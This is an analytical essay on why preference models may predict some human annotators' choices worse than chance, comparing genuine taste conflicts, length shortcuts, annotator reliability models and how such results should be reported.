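Suppose a pooled model did badly on an annotator's original 15 comparisons, and a researcher collects 200 new ones on topics the annotator usually asks about, each with a different prompt. The model predicts 76 correctly, which is 38%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 45%. If its true rate were 50%, the probability of a score this low or lower would be about 0.0004.

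Two weeks later the annotator judges 50 of the pairs again and makes the same choice on 41 of them, a retest consistency of 82%. This implies a slip rate of 10%, and correcting for slips gives an underlying agreement of (0.38 − 0.10)/0.80 = 35%. With only 50 repeats, the true consistency could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%, but the underlying agreement would still be between about 31% and 37%.

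So the annotator has stable preferences, and the model gets most of them wrong. Five other people then judge the same 200 pairs. Here are two possible sets of results:

| Result | Conflict | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator agrees with the majority of the five | 60 of 200 (30%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Pooled model agrees with that majority | 160 of 200 (80%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Accuracy of the annotator's own model | 70% | 70% |
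| Average accuracy of the other five people's models | 39% | 69% |
| Pooled model's score on 40 pairs of similar length | 15 of 40 (38%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Pooled model's score on the other 160 pairs | 61 of 160 (38%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
| Strong planted preference found | 18 of 20 runs | 18 of 20 runs |

In the conflict column, the pooled model predicts the other five people's choices well, and the annotator usually disagrees with them. Response length doesn't explain the disagreement. A model trained on the annotator's own labels predicts their choices much better than a model trained on anyone else's, so the disagreement follows a pattern that a model can learn.

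In the shortcut column, the annotator agrees with the majority as often as someone who shared the majority's tastes but made mistakes 10% of the time. The pooled model mispredicts every annotator's choices, but only when the responses differ in length. A model fitted to any one of the other five annotators predicts this annotator's choices about as well as a model fitted to this annotator does.

The planted preference matters more for the shortcut explanation, which depends on the annotator's own model having no real advantage. The method nearly always finds a strong planted preference, so the annotator probably doesn't have a strong one. If it found a weak planted preference in only 6 of 20 runs, the annotator could easily have a weak one that it missed.

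If the annotator's preferences conflict with those of other annotators, they need a personalised model, or at least a chatbot that doesn't rely on the pooled one. If the pooled model has learned a shortcut, personalisation might raise this annotator's score, but the pooled model would still be wrong about everyone else who asks similar questions.

### Why reversing the model doesn't settle it

Reversing the pooled model's predictions would make 124 of the 200 correct, or 62%. If there are no ties, the reversed accuracy is always 100% minus the original accuracy, so it adds no evidence that the annotator wants the opposite of what the model rewards. If the reversed model also does well on fresh comparisons, that only confirms that the original score wasn't luck.

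The reversed model gets 62% in both columns of the table. In the conflict column, it also gets about 62% on pairs of similar length. In the shortcut column, it gets 70% on pairs of different lengths but only 30% on pairs of similar length, because it now prefers short responses and also worse ones. A chatbot trained for this annotator with that model would probably learn to write short, bad answers.

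Reversing the model's predictions would also improve accuracy for an annotator whose labels were recorded backwards. The improvement is evidence of a reversed preference only if it holds on pairs where the suspected shortcut can't help and the researcher has ruled out a labelling fault.

### When both explanations are true

An annotator may really prefer short responses and also be unlucky enough to have a model with a length shortcut. Suppose the same 200 comparisons, with the same score of 76, turn out like this:

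| | Model sides with the majority | Model opposes the majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator sides with the majority** | 53 | 57 |
| **Annotator opposes the majority** | 67 | 23 |

The annotator agrees with the majority on 110 pairs (55%), and the model agrees with the majority on 120 (60%). If the model's mistakes were unrelated to the annotator's dissent, the model would score about 51% on this annotator. It scores 38% because it tends to err towards long responses while the annotator dissents in favour of short ones, so the model and the annotator rarely oppose the majority on the same pair.

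We can estimate how much each cause contributes by imagining that we removed it:

- A model that predicted the majority perfectly would get 110 right instead of 76, a gain of 34.
- If the annotator had the majority's tastes and still slipped 10% of the time, the existing model would get about 116 right, a gain of 40.
- With both changes, the model would get about 180 right, a gain of 104.

The separate gains add up to only 74, so the other 30 depend on removing both causes. There is no single correct way to divide those 30 between the model and the annotator. But either change alone would bring the score above 50%, so neither the annotator's taste nor the shortcut alone explains the below-chance score.

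These figures show that both causes are present, but not that either involves length. To test that, the researcher needs pairs of responses that differ only in length, like the concise and detailed versions in RM-Bench. If other people choose the longer version 50% of the time, the annotator chooses it 20% of the time and the model scores it higher 85% of the time, then the annotator has an unusual preference for brevity and the model scores longer responses too highly.

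The people who supplied the training data should judge these pairs too, if they are available. If they also choose the longer version 85% of the time, the model has learned their taste correctly, and the apparent shortcut is a conflict between their preferences and those of the people in the test.

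## How often are real annotators scored below chance?

A short search found no study that publishes a preference model's accuracy on each annotator in a dataset of human comparisons, so nobody seems to have counted how many annotators are scored below chance. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) comes closest, but it reports a distribution of estimated reliability scores, not accuracies. The search did not cover studies of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. However, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that Chatbot Arena's data lack stable user identifiers or detailed information about users, which limits what the data can reveal about individuals.

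An average accuracy gives only a rough idea of how many annotators are scored below chance. The table uses four averages from Eldagla and colleagues and assumes that annotators' true rates follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier invented example.

| Model | Tested on | Average accuracy | Annotators with a true rate below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | PRISM | 59.0% | 13% |
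| Fitted to PRISM | Community Alignment | 59.8% | 11% |
| Fitted to PRISM | PRISM | 63.3% | 5% |
| Fitted to Community Alignment | Community Alignment | 70.5% | 1% |

The last column depends heavily on the 8-point spread. With a spread of 5 points, the 5% in the third row would fall below 1%. But the table shows that the number of annotators below chance depends on the model as well as on the people. If the spread stayed the same, training on PRISM instead of Community Alignment would put about ten times as many Community Alignment annotators below chance.

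A smooth curve may also be the wrong shape, since a few strong dissenters could form a separate group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people rated harms and found that inconsistency varied continuously from person to person, with no separate group. This only weakly supports a smooth curve here, because inconsistency differs from disagreement.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

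The most direct evidence about real people comes from the method that Eldagla and colleagues call Reward Basis Decomposition. It starts from a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which turns each prompt x and response y into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). The method then learns a small number of directions in this space, which all users share, and gives each user a weight on each direction. User u's score for a response is

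r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u).

The columns of V are the directions, w̄ contains the shared weights, and δ_u contains the user's personal adjustments. Training fits all three together, using the Bradley-Terry formula and separate penalties on the size of the shared and personal parts. If we set every δ_u to zero, we get an ordinary pooled model, so the difference in accuracy with and without the personal parts measures what they contribute.

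The weights can be positive or negative, which matters a lot for people who disagree with the majority. Suppose the only direction rewards formality. A user with a weight of 1 prefers formal responses, and a user with a weight of −1 prefers casual ones. If weights can't be negative, users can differ in how much they care about formality, but the model can never rank the casual response higher. LoRe, the earlier method, has this restriction and also requires each user's weights to add up to 1. With one direction, every user's weight is then 1, so they all get the same scores.

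With one direction, LoRe scored 50.9% on the 60 synthetic users and Reward Basis Decomposition scored 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8%, because it could learn a direction and its opposite and divide each user's weight between them. So a model with non-negative weights can represent a dissenter, but it needs an extra direction to do it. If a personalised model of this kind scores below chance on someone, it is worth checking whether the model could have represented that person's taste.

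### Results on real annotators

Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 people with at least 50 usable comparisons from the English-language data in Community Alignment. The median was 225 comparisons per person. They fitted the model with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 directions, using five random seeds for each. They also used all 1,029 people in PRISM's published training and test split, most of whom had far fewer comparisons.

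On Community Alignment, the shared direction predicted 67% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 64% for the general reward model. Adding the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the whole improvement came from what the annotators had in common.

Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths for the penalty on the personal parts, including zero, and none helped, so too strong a penalty doesn't seem to be why those parts had no effect. Looking only at the people with the most data didn't help either (141 had at least 200 comparisons, and 37 had at least 250).

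They also fitted the shared parts to 140 people, then learned personal parts for the other 60 from 5 to 50 comparisons each. On average, the personalised predictions were never better than the shared direction's, and were 1.2 points worse with 5 comparisons and 0.5 points worse with 50.

This result fits the earlier comparison, in which a user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's for synthetic users and about equally accurate for real ones. The comparison isn't entirely independent evidence, because the personal parts fitted to real users were so small that everyone's direction was nearly the same.

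In one test, 941 Community Alignment annotators were split into two halves and a shared direction was fitted to each. The first half's direction was right on 67.0% of the second half's held-out comparisons and the second half's own direction was right on 67.2%, so what the model learned about the group hardly depended on which annotators it learned from.

### How many dissenters could this miss?

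We can estimate how large a minority with the opposite taste would have to be to show up in the Community Alignment result. Suppose the shared direction is right 67% of the time for most people and 33% of the time for that minority. If the personal parts learned to reverse the direction for the minority, accuracy on each member would rise by 34 points, from 33% to 67%.

If 5% of people belonged to the minority, overall accuracy would rise by 1.7 points, about nine times the standard deviation. If 1% did (two people out of 200), it would rise by about 0.3 points, which could easily go unnoticed. So complete opposites are probably rare in this sample, as long as the method can learn reversed preferences from the available data.

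The method can detect a strong preference. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 comparisons per user. But they tried only two strengths, one eight times the other, and the method easily detected both, so we don't know how weak a preference has to be before the method misses it.

Mild dissent would be very hard to notice. If the model's true accuracy across annotators had a mean of 67% and a standard deviation of 8 points, it would be below 50% for about 2% of them, and only slightly below for most of those. Reversing the model's predictions for exactly those people would raise overall accuracy by about 0.1 points.

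In the fits with a single direction, the personal part can change a prediction only by reversing the shared direction, so any change in accuracy must come from the 13 reversed fits out of 1,000. The researchers fitted each of 200 people five times, so those 13 fits involve between 3 and 13 people.

With one direction, the personal parts again lowered overall accuracy by 0.07 points. If the reversed users had a typical number of comparisons, reversal lowered their accuracy by about 5 points each, from roughly 53% to 47%. They would then be people whose choices the shared direction could barely predict, rather than people with preferences opposite to it.

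They might also have been ordinary users with little data. Someone with 50 comparisons would have had about 30 for training, and an unrepresentative 30 could have caused the reversal. Each such user had only about ten held-out comparisons, so if accuracy on these users fell from 67% to 33%, overall accuracy would drop by about 0.1 points, which also fits the reported figure.

Either way, the count of 13 reversed fits does not measure how many annotators a pooled model scored below chance. It may include people with ordinary tastes and omit dissenters whose weights stayed positive because of the penalty.

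All these results also depend on how one general reward model represents the responses. If that representation doesn't capture a difference that matters to people, such as a particular kind of humour, no set of weights can recover it.

### Disagreements that the responses don't reveal

PRISM has another limitation, which more comparisons per person wouldn't fix. Annotators can only reveal a preference if the responses differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the responses are secular, annotators who want a religious answer can't show that preference.

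In a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, participants responded to everyday prompts by choosing between a standard chatbot response and three others that researchers had selected to express different values. Their choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model contained at least one that expressed traditional values.

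Someone with traditional values who judges such a set has to choose on other grounds, such as clarity, and may well agree with everyone else about those. A preference model could then score 65% on this person in PRISM but far below 50% on pairs with one religious and one secular answer. An above-chance score therefore doesn't show that the model's preferences match an annotator's values.

Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment to avoid this. They asked a single language model to write four responses representing diverse values, which in their tests raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. This makes it harder to blame limited choice for the lack of any personal effect in Community Alignment. But that result is an average over every kind of prompt, and a person who disagrees with most others about religion may agree with them about travel tips.

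Community Alignment could also provide the missing count. For more than 2,500 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers could calculate how often many of the annotators agree with the majority and compare that with a preference model's accuracy on each annotator. The only human majority-agreement rates given earlier, for five annotators who compared Reddit summaries, ranged from 81% to 87%.

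### Asking the same people two years later

For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back about two years after the original study, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. All but some of the prompted ones used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model:

- The generic chatbot had no further training.
- The pooled chatbot had trained on everyone's PRISM preferences.
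- The personalised chatbot had trained on the same data and also learned a code for each participant.
- The prompted chatbot received a written description of the participant.

When participants saw one response from each chatbot, they preferred the personalised chatbot's in 31.8% of trials, the pooled one's in 28.5%, the generic one's in 22.0% and the prompted one's in 17.7%. After full conversations, participants rated the pooled chatbot 4.3 points above the generic one on a 100-point scale, and the personalised chatbot 1.5 points above the pooled one. About three quarters of the personalised chatbot's advantage over the generic one therefore came from training on other people's preferences together with the participant's own.

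The extra 1.5 points were statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each chatbot first was not. Changes in taste probably don't explain the small gain, since 92% of participants said their 2023 description of what they wanted from AI still applied. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled chatbot may already adapt to people based on the topics they raise. If people who ask about a certain subject tend to like a certain style, a chatbot can learn this without knowing who is asking.

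This evidence is about how much people like chatbots, so it doesn't measure how accurately a preference model would predict their choices. The results are also averages, which would barely have changed if the pooled training had made the chatbot worse for 3% of participants. About two thirds of the original participants didn't return, and we don't know whether the people who disliked the chatbots most were less likely to do so.

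PRISM-X also shows how consistently people report their preferences. Participants rated and ranked the four chatbots at the end of each trial, and the two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues also report a Kendall's tau of 0.57, which is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there were no ties, ratings and rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs.

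If the disagreements were random slips, equally common in both methods, the slip rate would be about 12%. A perfect preference model would then score 88%, and a model with exactly the opposite preferences would score 12%. Participants gave both answers within minutes of each other. Their choices would probably be less consistent after a few weeks, which would bring both scores closer to 50%.

### Are dissenters harder to predict?

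Annotators with unusual ratings seem to be harder to predict, even for models designed to predict individuals. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hate speech. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people gave the same text a different rating. The algorithms made larger errors on the held-out ratings of annotators who disagreed more with others. The number of ratings an annotator had given made no significant difference.

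These results are more general than anything from PRISM, but they concern ratings of single texts. The error measure has no chance level equivalent to 50%, so we can't tell whether the predictions for any annotator were worse than guessing. Carelessness could also explain part of the pattern, since a careless annotator disagrees with others more often and is harder to predict.

### Why constructed users give stronger results

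The clearest below-chance scores all come from constructed users, such as the DSP users with rare tastes (31%) and User 8 (35%). No comparable score has been found for a real person. Only one of Raj's PRISM participants had a negative slope, although shrinkage would have hidden some others.

Researchers often construct users so that strong disagreement is common. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, provides two examples. In its first experiment, each user either likes or dislikes each of 13 features, such as length or the number of adverbs. When likes and dislikes are equally common, two users agree on only about half of the features, so a pooled model has no general taste to learn.

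In the second experiment, ten existing reward models simulated the users, and the researchers removed every comparison on which two or fewer users opposed the majority. No majority in the remaining comparisons had more than seven members, so average agreement with the majority was at most 70%. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can learn individual tastes, but it removes the comparisons on which a pooled model would do well for everyone.

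The synthetic users in Eldagla and colleagues' study also never judged close calls, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the user had a clear preference. Real annotators have to, and their scores on close calls will tend towards 50%.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) simulated reversals of taste in PRISM users. Models that didn't update chose worse responses than random selection, with an average reward of 0.480 compared with 0.537. Because the reversals were simulated, this doesn't show that real people's tastes reverse.

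The same method can also perform better on simulated users than on real ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a set of basic tastes from simulated users, then infers each new user's mixture of them. After 10 or 20 choices from a simulated user, the personalised responses beat the standard ones 83% to 85% of the time. For 28 real volunteers, after 15 choices each, they won 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%).

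Even the 67% may not be entirely due to personalisation. Some of the changes might have pleased everyone, and the volunteers never saw responses tailored to somebody else for comparison. The method also needs several people to judge the same pairs. PRISM doesn't provide this, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to supply the missing judgements, and their PRISM results are partly about simulated people.

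Constructed users can understate disagreement as well as exaggerate it. The Google DeepMind researchers expect real people to differ more than reward models do, because each reward model averages many people's preferences. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, using that person's profile, the simulated participants' conversations were much more alike than the real ones. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it reproduced the chatbots' relative popularity almost perfectly but picked the same favourite as the real participant only 40% of the time.

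## Does systematic disagreement show that an annotator is unreliable?

A researcher may conclude that an annotator who consistently disagrees with both the model and the majority has unusual tastes. In crowdsourcing, where many people do small paid tasks online, researchers have usually concluded that such an annotator is making mistakes or acting in bad faith. Depending on the explanation they accept, researchers may keep the annotator's comparisons as preferences, discard them, or count them as votes for the opposite response.

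### How reliability models use reversed answers

The crowdsourcing approach goes back to medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answer for any patient. The model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each recorded answer for each possible true answer. The algorithm alternates between two steps until the estimates settle:

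1. Estimate the true answers from the recorded ones, taking each observer's error rates into account.
2. Re-estimate each observer's error rates by comparing their answers with the estimated true ones.

If there are only two possible answers and the observer is equally good at recognising both, the table reduces to a single reliability q, the probability of giving the right answer. Each vote for an answer changes its log odds by log(q/(1 − q)), which is negative if q is below one half. So someone who is right 20% of the time provides as much information as someone who is right 80% of the time, but their vote for an answer is evidence against it.

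An annotator who is usually wrong can overturn a unanimous vote. Suppose three annotators all choose response A, but two of them pick the better response 70% of the time and the third does so only 10% of the time. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are now (0.7/0.3)² × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.6, which gives response B a 62% chance of being better.

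The GLAD model, introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009), accounts for the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each annotator. The probability of a correct label is sigmoid(αβ), where α is the annotator's ability and β, which is always positive, is larger for easier items. An annotator with a negative α can tell the two answers apart but usually gives the wrong one, through malice or a consistent misunderstanding.

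Researchers tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which 20 crowd workers had sorted into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote. When the researchers added simulated workers who tended to give the wrong answer, the accuracy of the majority vote fell steeply, while GLAD identified these workers and flipped their labels.

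Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, applied the idea to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, extends the Bradley-Terry formula by giving annotator k a reliability η between 0 and 1:

P(k prefers A to B) = η × sigmoid(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − η) × sigmoid(s(B) − s(A)).

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores that the model assumes all annotators share. If η is 1, this is the ordinary formula. If η is one half, the probability is always 50%, so the annotator's comparisons have no effect on the scores. The paper calls these annotators spammers. It calls annotators with an η near 0 "malicious or poorly informed", and the model treats each of their choices as a vote for the other item.

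Chen and colleagues tried this on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary formula. The gain is small, but these annotators were already good at the task, and the model estimated that about half of them were perfect.

### The same choices from two different people

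Reliability models need some outside information to determine which annotators are right. If we reverse the sign of every score in Crowd-BT and replace each annotator's η with 1 − η, the probability of every comparison stays exactly the same. The comparisons therefore can't show whether most annotators are right or most are wrong.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators with an average reliability of 33%. When Crowd-BT started by assuming that everyone was reliable, it ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly, so its ranking was almost reversed. The researchers then used five pairs with known answers to make a rough first estimate of each annotator's reliability, and the share of correctly ordered pairs rose to 89.7%.

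The same ambiguity affects a single annotator, even if we trust everyone else. Let r be the reward that the model learned from other people, and suppose this annotator prefers A to B with probability

sigmoid(−b(r(A) − r(B))), where b is positive.

An annotator who systematically disagrees could share the common reward r but have a negative reliability, −b. They could equally have an ordinary reliability, b, and a reward of −r. Both descriptions give the same choice probabilities for every possible pair, so collecting more comparisons would not show which is correct.

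The ambiguity is complete only when the annotator wants the exact opposite of what the model rewards. In the earlier example, an annotator reverses three of a model's four equally weighted features, which gives an accuracy of 33%. Suppose the feature they agree on is correctness. Crowd-BT would attribute the low accuracy to low reliability, which implies that the annotator would usually choose the incorrect response when two responses differed only in correctness. The annotator would actually choose the correct one, so a few comparisons of this kind can rule out a general reversal.

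### What can break the tie

The most useful evidence comes from comparisons with a known right answer. For example, two responses might be identical except that one gives 7 × 8 as 56 and the other as 54. An annotator with unusual tastes in style will still choose 56, but one who has the rating scale backwards will choose 54.

A few comparisons with known right answers can help distinguish reversed choices from guessing. An annotator whose choices are reversed, but who slips 10% of the time, has a 74% chance of getting at most one of ten right, compared with 1% for someone who guesses.

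But the right answers must not depend on taste. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers without an expert can take known-answer pairs from the data by choosing those that more than ten annotators judged and at least 90% agreed on. That seems reasonable for reading difficulty. For preferences between chatbot responses, it would make a small minority wrong by definition, so the test couldn't show whether those annotators were unreliable or just had different preferences.

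Failing such a test doesn't prove bad faith, because a misread scale or a swapped data file gives the same result. Asking annotators for their reasons can help. An annotator who has the scale backwards will probably praise the response that the file lists as rejected. If an annotator instead says a response was "too long to read on my phone", we can check whether that reason predicts their choices on new pairs, as it should if it is the real one.

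Attention checks, such as an item whose text tells the annotator to pick the response on the left, are of limited use in explaining a below-chance score. They catch people who don't read, but carelessness usually moves a score towards 50%, and a malicious annotator who wants to be paid will take care to pass. Repeated items can't distinguish an annotator who misunderstood the task from one who has different preferences, because both can answer consistently.

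### Facts, tastes and values

Researchers tested GLAD and Crowd-BT on tasks with right answers, so an annotator could be wrong. One task involved two kinds of smile that use different muscles, and another involved documents with established reading levels. Whitehill and colleagues also used pictures of "Greebles", computer-generated creatures whose sex is known.

Chatbot comparisons involve questions of fact, taste and value. If one response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition and the other says entanglement, an annotator who prefers the second for its physics is mistaken, however many others agree. If one response is in verse and the other is a numbered list, an annotator can record their preference incorrectly, but they can't be wrong to like verse. Questions of value are harder to classify. Some may have right answers, but a majority vote among annotators doesn't establish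 what those answers are.

Even on factual questions, a reliability model can be wrong about an annotator when the majority is wrong. These models assume that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true answer is known. That assumption is false if nine novices share a misconception that affects most of the questions. A single expert who judged the same questions would disagree with them most of the time, and the model would classify the expert as malicious or poorly informed.

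Shared tastes break the assumption in the same way. Suppose seven annotators always prefer detailed responses and three always prefer brief ones. An algorithm that starts from the majority vote will give the seven a reliability near 100% and the three a reliability near 0%. It will then count the three votes for brevity as votes for detail. A 70–30 split therefore looks almost unanimous, and the model is more confident than if it had ignored the minority.

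Estimating reliability separately for different kinds of comparison can reduce this problem. Suppose an annotator agrees with the known answer on 95% of factual pairs but with the majority on only 30% of pairs that differ in style. On an even mix, their overall agreement would be 62.5%. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the annotator is mediocre at everything, when they actually judge facts very well and have unusual tastes in style.

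### Two interpretations of the same data

Two papers analysed the same preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and treated the disagreements in them very differently.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* adapts Dawid and Skene's model to chatbot training in a method called RGPO. The method assumes that every comparison has a "latent true preference", which the paper describes as a statistical summary of people's judgements rather than an objectively correct answer. An annotator's reliability is the probability that they record the true preference, averaged equally over its three possible values (A, B or a tie).

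The estimated reliabilities of MultiPref's 227 annotators average 0.65. Most lie between 0.5 and 0.8, but a tail falls below 0.4. The paper attributes this tail mainly to annotators who had labelled too few comparisons for their estimates to stabilise.

Some of the people below 0.4 in this tail may still be above chance, because with three possible answers, an annotator whose answers carry no information has an expected reliability of one third. The average can also hide dissent. Someone who recognises every tie but always reverses A and B would have probabilities of answering correctly of 0, 1 and 0, which also average one third. We would need the whole confusion matrix to distinguish this person from someone who guesses.

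The HelpSteer2 figures are even weaker evidence about individuals. That dataset has no annotator identities, so the researchers used each annotation's position in the list instead. The lowest of the six resulting reliabilities, 0.48, may reflect annotations from many people.

*Diverging Preferences* approaches the disagreements from the other direction, by asking what caused them. Annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these and sorted the causes into ten categories. These are six of them:

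| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A comparison can have more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The paper concludes that style or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, and that most of them reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

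This is good evidence against treating all dissent as noise, but the categories involve judgement. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the prompts and responses, and when three of them independently labelled the same examples, their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two responses can also differ in length without length being the reason for anyone's choice.

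The paper also counts comparisons rather than annotators. If 38% of disagreements involve length, it could be because some annotators always prefer brief responses, or because all annotators occasionally do. Only the first would make an annotator consistently disagree with a model. MultiPref identifies its annotators, so a researcher could take those with low reliabilities and plenty of data, and check whether they dissent mostly on style or mostly on pairs where one response contains an error. If they dissent mostly on pairs with errors, they might well be unreliable.

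### Annotators with no preference to record

The annotator may also have no particular preference. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a "non-attitude", a term from public opinion research. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had no opinion and answered because someone asked.

One participant in PRISM rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. In other cases the person may have formed a preference on the spot. A participant gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

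Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a participant gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, and four as measurement problems, such as not reading the response. Only one looked like a real but unsettled preference. The cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so we can't infer from these proportions how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

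Non-attitudes, or answers given without a real opinion, pull a score towards 50%, as random slips do, so they are a poor explanation for a true score below chance. An exception would be an annotator who falls back on a habit, such as picking the shorter response to finish sooner. Their labels would look like those of someone who prefers brevity, unless they chose differently when given more time or better pay.

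### Should researchers filter out unreliable annotators?

The best argument for filtering or down-weighting is that it seems to produce better chatbots on average. RGPO drops comparisons that it classifies as ties, and gives the remaining ones more weight when reliable annotators agree. In the paper's tests, which covered three training methods, two base models, two datasets and three benchmark measures, RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results and worsened four. For example, a Llama 3 model trained on MultiPref won 46.6% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with RGPO and 43.7% without it.

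Identifying unreliable annotators may not be responsible for all of this improvement. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally, so it also removed many contested comparisons. A simpler filter, which dropped the comparisons annotators said they were least confident about, reached 45.2% on Arena-Hard. That is about half of the improvement, and it doesn't require a judgement about anyone's reliability. On AlpacaEval 2, the filter helped much less or did slight harm, depending on the measure.

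These benchmarks also can't show how much filtering harms people with minority preferences. They rely on a language model to judge which response is better, and *Diverging Preferences* found that such judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree. The chatbot's win rate could still rise if RGPO made it worse for the 10% of people who want brief answers.

Filtering annotators can also shift the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, relative to that person's ratings in general. The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the less consistent half therefore makes the overall judgement stricter.

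According to the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix's simulation with panels of five annotators, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't give the number of prompts or explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Since verdicts changed whichever half remained, some of the prompts must have been borderline.

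The measure of inconsistency is debatable too. Someone who rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm as harmless and a request for methods as very harmful will have high variance within that theme, but both ratings may be carefully considered. Filtering could therefore remove some people because they distinguish between prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering on such diagnostics produces better preference models is still an open question.

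Much of the dispute arises because "unreliable" can mean that an annotator disagrees with their own earlier choices or with other people's. Removing annotators who contradict themselves mostly removes noise, provided that the researcher measures this inconsistency with repeated items. Removing annotators who disagree with others is justified when the comparisons have known answers, but otherwise it removes the people whose preferences the model predicts worst. A sensible policy would be to exclude annotators who fail known-answer items or can't reproduce their own choices, correct any reversed labels, and keep those who consistently disagree with others.

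Excluding dissenters from the test data as well can make a model look better than it is. If a model is 65% accurate on 95 annotators and 35% accurate on another five, its average accuracy across annotators is 63.5%. Dropping those five raises the average to 65% without changing the model's predictions, so readers need to know about any exclusions.

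## How should below-chance scores be reported?

Dropping dissenting annotators from the test data hides them, and so does reporting only the mean accuracy across all annotators. A list of low scores alone is no better, because many of the annotators on it may be there by luck.

### Every score, with its comparison count

A report should first give every annotator's score, with the number of comparisons behind it and a confidence interval. Without the counts, 5 correct out of 15 looks the same as 50 out of 150, since both are 33%. The 95% interval is 15% to 58% for the first and 26% to 41% for the second, so only the second is good evidence that the true rate is below 50%.

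A funnel plot, which health researchers use to compare hospitals, shows all of this in one picture. Each annotator is a dot, with the number of comparisons on the horizontal axis and the model's accuracy on the vertical axis. The researcher draws a band that would contain about 95% of the dots if the model's true accuracy were the same for every annotator. If that accuracy is 63%, the band runs from about 39% to 87% at 15 comparisons and from about 51% to 75% at 60. A score of 40% is therefore unremarkable for an annotator with 15 comparisons but very unusual for one with 60.

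The report should also state how it counts scores of exactly 50%. With a true rate of 63% and 16 comparisons each, 9% of annotators would score below 50% by luck and another 11% would score exactly 50%. "Below chance" would then describe 9% of annotators, and "no better than chance" would describe 20%.

### The number that luck would produce

A report should give the number of annotators on whom the model scored below 50% right next to the number expected by chance. In the earlier PRISM calculation, luck alone produced about 150 such scores, but a reader told only that a model scored below 50% on 150 of 1,029 annotators will probably conclude that it works against one person in seven. To get the expected number, the researcher calculates, for each annotator, the probability that the model would score below 50% if its true rate on them were the overall average, then adds up these probabilities.

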